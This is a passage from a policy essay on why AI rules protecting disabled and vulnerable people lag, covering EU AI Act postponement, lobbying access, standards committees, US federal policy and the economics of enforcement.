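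Comparing these figures directly would be misleading, because chips cost far more than lawyers and a regulator doesn't need a data centre. A more useful test is whether an authority has enough staff for its job. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, welcomes the AI Office's new powers but warns that the office already struggles to do its work with the staff it has.

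Equality gets public money too. The European Disability Forum's *EU Disability Strategy and budget* reports that the next EU budget is to include 3.6 billion euros for equality-related actions, more than three times what is firmly committed to the gigafactories. But that money has to last seven years, and AI is only a small part of what it could pay for.

### Meetings and committee seats

The difference in access is clearer. The tech industry spends about 151 million euros a year lobbying the EU, including 10 million from Meta, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). The European Disability Forum spent between 1.25 and 1.5 million euros on all its lobbying in 2022, according to LobbyFacts' *European Disability Forum*. Its AI policy officer, Kave Noori, started in January 2023, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview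 with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*. By then the AI Act had been under negotiation for 21 months.

Non-governmental organisations make up 27 per cent of registered lobbyists but took part in only 16 per cent of the 27,523 lobby meetings that the Commission recorded between December 2024 and April 2026. Kergueno (2026) also reports in *Who really has the EU's ear?* that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access represent corporate interests. While preparing its package of digital amendments, the Commission held five workshops on how the existing rules worked in practice. The 138 participants included 114 companies and nine civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

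Campaign groups compiled most of these figures, partly from lobbyists' self-declared budgets, and the meetings covered every subject from farming to banking. The Commission also has good reason to ask companies which rules are hard to follow, since companies have to comply with them. Disability groups have some access too. The European Disability Forum's *What EDF achieved in Artificial Intelligence (AI) policy in 2025* mentions consultations with the Commission on the AI Act. But participants in a workshop with 114 companies will talk mostly about paperwork and very little about what happens to a rejected applicant.

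The members of JTC 21, the European committee that writes the AI standards, are hard to identify. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of them, largely from what they had posted online. Of these, 55 per cent came from companies and consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

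The European Commission (2025) accepted at the time that industry had the majority on the committee. In February 2026, however, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that in an internal survey civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the members. Both counts could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee does not publish its members' employers. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more open.

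ANEC, an association that represents consumers in standards work, has experts in all the committee's working groups. But the EU gives it an average of 1.37 million euros a year, which has to cover standards for every kind of product.

### US federal policy since 2025

The White House set out its AI priorities in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which contains more than 90 measures to speed up AI development, build data centres and promote American AI abroad. Under the plan, federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should review past investigations and orders that might hold back innovation.

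The FTC's best-known response concerned Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr of helping users deceive shoppers, because the tool added invented details, and issued an order barring it from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the order and set it aside, citing the Action Plan and concluding that the original complaint had not shown a breach of the law.

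The reversal is weaker evidence of indifference to consumers than it may seem. Two of the five commissioners had voted against the order in 2024, partly because the complaint did not identify a false review that anyone had posted. The FTC also left the accessiBe order in place and later investigated chatbot companies. But other companies now know that an AI settlement may not last if the administration changes.

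The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. An executive order cannot override a state law; overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

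Children's safety is the exception. The December order asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but not state laws on child safety. In May 2025 Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It passed the House 409 to 2 after teenage girls campaigned for it. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are Republicans and the other is a Democrat. Disabled adults have no comparable support. While politicians of both parties promised to protect children from chatbots, the employment commission told staff to close disparate impact complaints and the Justice Department postponed its website accessibility rule.

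The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027, when they will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from companies and agencies. A strong AI law has become more likely, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. He also still directs the agencies, so the election does not by itself reopen a discrimination complaint or bring the website rule forward.

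### The EU's power over the market

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow it to, and the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, the power to make rules for the internal market. This helps explain why the Act resembles a product safety law. It requires companies to prepare documents, complete checks and attach a conformity mark before they sell a system, but it does much less for people the system later harms.

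However, lawmakers have used the same power to give people strong rights. The EU's 1995 data protection directive was an internal market law, yet it gave people a right to compensation and limited fully automated decisions. The European Accessibility Act and the directive on collective actions by consumers also rest on Article 114, as did the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew for reasons unrelated to its legal basis. Article 114 therefore explains the form of the AI Act better than it explains why the Act gives people no right to damages. It also cannot explain why the United States, where it does not apply, has similar gaps.

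### Fear of losing a race

Politicians say they are worried about falling behind. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technology, called the gigafactories' computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe", McNeil reports. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's economy shaped the Commission's plans, has demanded a "radical simplification" of the GDPR and a pause to the AI Act, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The Commission wants to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25 per cent, and half the proposals in its 2026 work programme were meant to simplify existing rules.

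Fear of a race is probably the best explanation for the timing of the EU's postponement. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy professor Philip Haynes also sees a shift from protecting rights to removing obstacles for business. But fear of a race doesn't explain which duties lawmakers postponed. Europe's main handicaps are expensive electricity, a shortage of private investment and dependence on foreign chips. These don't get worse when a supermarket tells job applicants that software ranks them.

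Some of the worst cases also began before talk of an AI race became common. The Dutch tax authority began scoring parents in 2013, and Arkansas introduced its care algorithm in 2016. They wanted consistent decisions and fewer wrong payments, and neither was trying to build an industry.

### Organised companies and scattered victims

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Suppose a change in the law saves 20 companies 20 million euros each and costs each of 400 million people one euro. The total gain equals the total loss, but only the companies have enough at stake individually to hire a lobbyist.

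AI harms are often severe for a few people who cannot find one another. A blind applicant who fails a picture test has no way of knowing that other blind applicants failed it too. By contrast, the Commission could estimate that its AI amendment would save between 297 and 433 million euros, mostly by reducing paperwork. It considered the changes technical, so it did not prepare a full impact assessment. It also expected no change in the effect on fundamental rights, since the same systems would face the same requirements. That reasoning leaves out the people those systems assess during the extra sixteen months before the requirements apply.

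LobbyControl argues that the Commission's package closely follows the demands of large tech companies. Many governments wanted the same changes, so similar wording does not prove that the companies persuaded the Commission. Companies also did not get everything the Commission had proposed. Under its proposal, providers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules would no longer have to register them. BEUC objected that outsiders would then not know how often companies used the exemption, and lawmakers kept a shorter form of registration. They also kept a weakened duty on companies to train their staff, which the Commission had wanted to replace with encouragement from governments.

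Scattered victims can organise if something brings them together. The families who sued Character.AI lived in different states, but they could tell the public about a particular child and conversation. An unexplained rejection email is much harder to campaign about.

### Harms that nobody reports

Few people complain about AI systems, so an authority that waits for complaints may conclude that there is no problem and spend its time elsewhere. New York City's audit law for hiring software drew two complaints in two years. A company that expects no complaints also has less reason to obey the law.

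In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to calculate an expected penalty, which is to multiply the probability of a sanction by its size. A company that cares only about money will break the law if obeying it costs more than the expected penalty.

In an invented example, a company would have to spend 400,000 euros to make its hiring test work for disabled applicants, and the fine for not doing so is 5 million euros. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone complains, a 20 per cent chance that the authority investigates a complaint, and a 50 per cent chance that an investigation ends in a fine. The chance of a fine is therefore 3 per cent.

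| Situation | Chance of a complaint | Chance of a fine | Size of fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants do not know about the software | 30% | 3% | €5 million | €150,000 |
| The same, with the fine doubled | 30% | 3% | €10 million | €300,000 |
| The employer must tell applicants about the software | 90% | 9% | €5 million | €450,000 |

Even if the fine doubled, breaking the law would still be cheaper than fixing the test. A notice to applicants, which costs almost nothing, would make fixing the test the cheaper option, and so would an authority with enough staff to investigate 60 per cent of complaints. The AI Act's maximum fines run to millions of euros, but the chance of being fined is low because lawmakers postponed the duty to notify applicants and many countries were late in naming their authorities.

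The real figures from New York are worse. The city found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 possible violations. If that means a violation has a 1 in 17 chance of being caught, and the city imposed its maximum fine of 1,500 dollars once for each violation it found, the expected penalty would be about 88 dollars, which is less than the price of an audit. Bad publicity and legal fees would add to the penalty, and many companies obey the law without making this calculation.

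A lack of complaints cannot be the whole explanation, because some people complained loudly and still waited for years. Most appeals against the care cuts in Arkansas failed, and so did Dutch parents' early court cases. Those governments heard the complaints but either did not believe them or thought the rules left them no choice.

### Duties that are hard to standardise

Engineers can agree on how hot a toaster may get far more easily than on how much bias a hiring program may have. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doubts that standards can answer the legal and political questions in the AI Act. Standards often describe a process, such as how to check data, and a company can follow it fully and still sell a program that rejects blind people. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who worked on standards for years, made this point to Corporate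 Europe Observatory.

The European Commission rejected an existing international standard for managing AI as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the two define risk differently. Such a standard mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, such as a lawsuit from a rejected job applicant, while the Act is concerned with risks to other people, such as the applicant unfairly losing the job.

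The duties to notify applicants, assess effects on rights and explain decisions did not depend on the late standards, because they are in articles that the Commission did not ask the standards bodies to cover. Its request covers only Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which deal with matters such as data quality, accuracy and the design of human oversight.

Website accessibility is an even better counterexample. WCAG 2.1, published in 2018, turned a disability right into criteria that developers can test, yet the US Justice Department still postponed its accessibility rule. A finished standard may be necessary for some duties, but it does not guarantee that a government will enforce them on time.

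### The case for faster AI

Many people who want fewer AI rules also care about vulnerable users, and they have a serious argument that regulation can delay tools that help those users. AI already describes photographs to blind people, captions conversations for deaf people and puts official letters into plain language. For someone who would otherwise need to ask a relative or pay an assistant, such a tool can provide privacy as well as convenience. If regulation delays it by a year, everyone who would have used it goes without it for that year, and no court or newspaper will record the loss.

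European rules have probably delayed some AI tools that help disabled people. From spring 2024, people in the United States could ask Meta's camera glasses to describe what was in front of them. Users in the EU waited about a year longer, and Meta blamed Europe's complicated rules for the slow launch of its AI features there. Blind people are among the keenest users of these glasses. Some systems on the AI Act's high-risk list could also help vulnerable people. A hiring program may be fairer than a manager who dislikes employing disabled people, and software that looks for benefit errors could also find people who receive too little.

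General law also has a better record so far than laws written for AI. The Bocconi student used data protection law, Orion Newby relied on his university's own rules, and the people who won back their care hours in Arkansas relied on the right to a proper explanation from the state. By early December 2026, no one appeared to have received anything under the AI Act. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank partly funded by companies, argues in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) that the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act already protect children and sensitive data. It warns that a broad new duty towards "vulnerable" consumers could backfire, because a company would have to identify addicts to avoid showing them betting adverts, and might profile everyone to do so. The centre would rather ban particular practices.

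Specific bans can avoid some of the problems of vague duties. For example, a ban on late-night betting offers to anyone who has just lost heavily would protect compulsive gamblers without requiring a diagnosis. Similarly, Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing in Verfassungsblog, praises the EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images because it deals with a specific, proven problem. Raposo also argues that if Europe regulates its own AI industry out of existence, the people the AI Act is meant to protect will be no better off.

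The argument does much less to justify the postponement itself. Tools that describe pictures or caption speech are not normally high-risk, so delaying the rules for hiring and benefits software does not bring these tools to anyone sooner. General law also works best for people who, like Newby, know what happened to them, and most rejected job applicants do not. The duty to notify those applicants is already short and clear.
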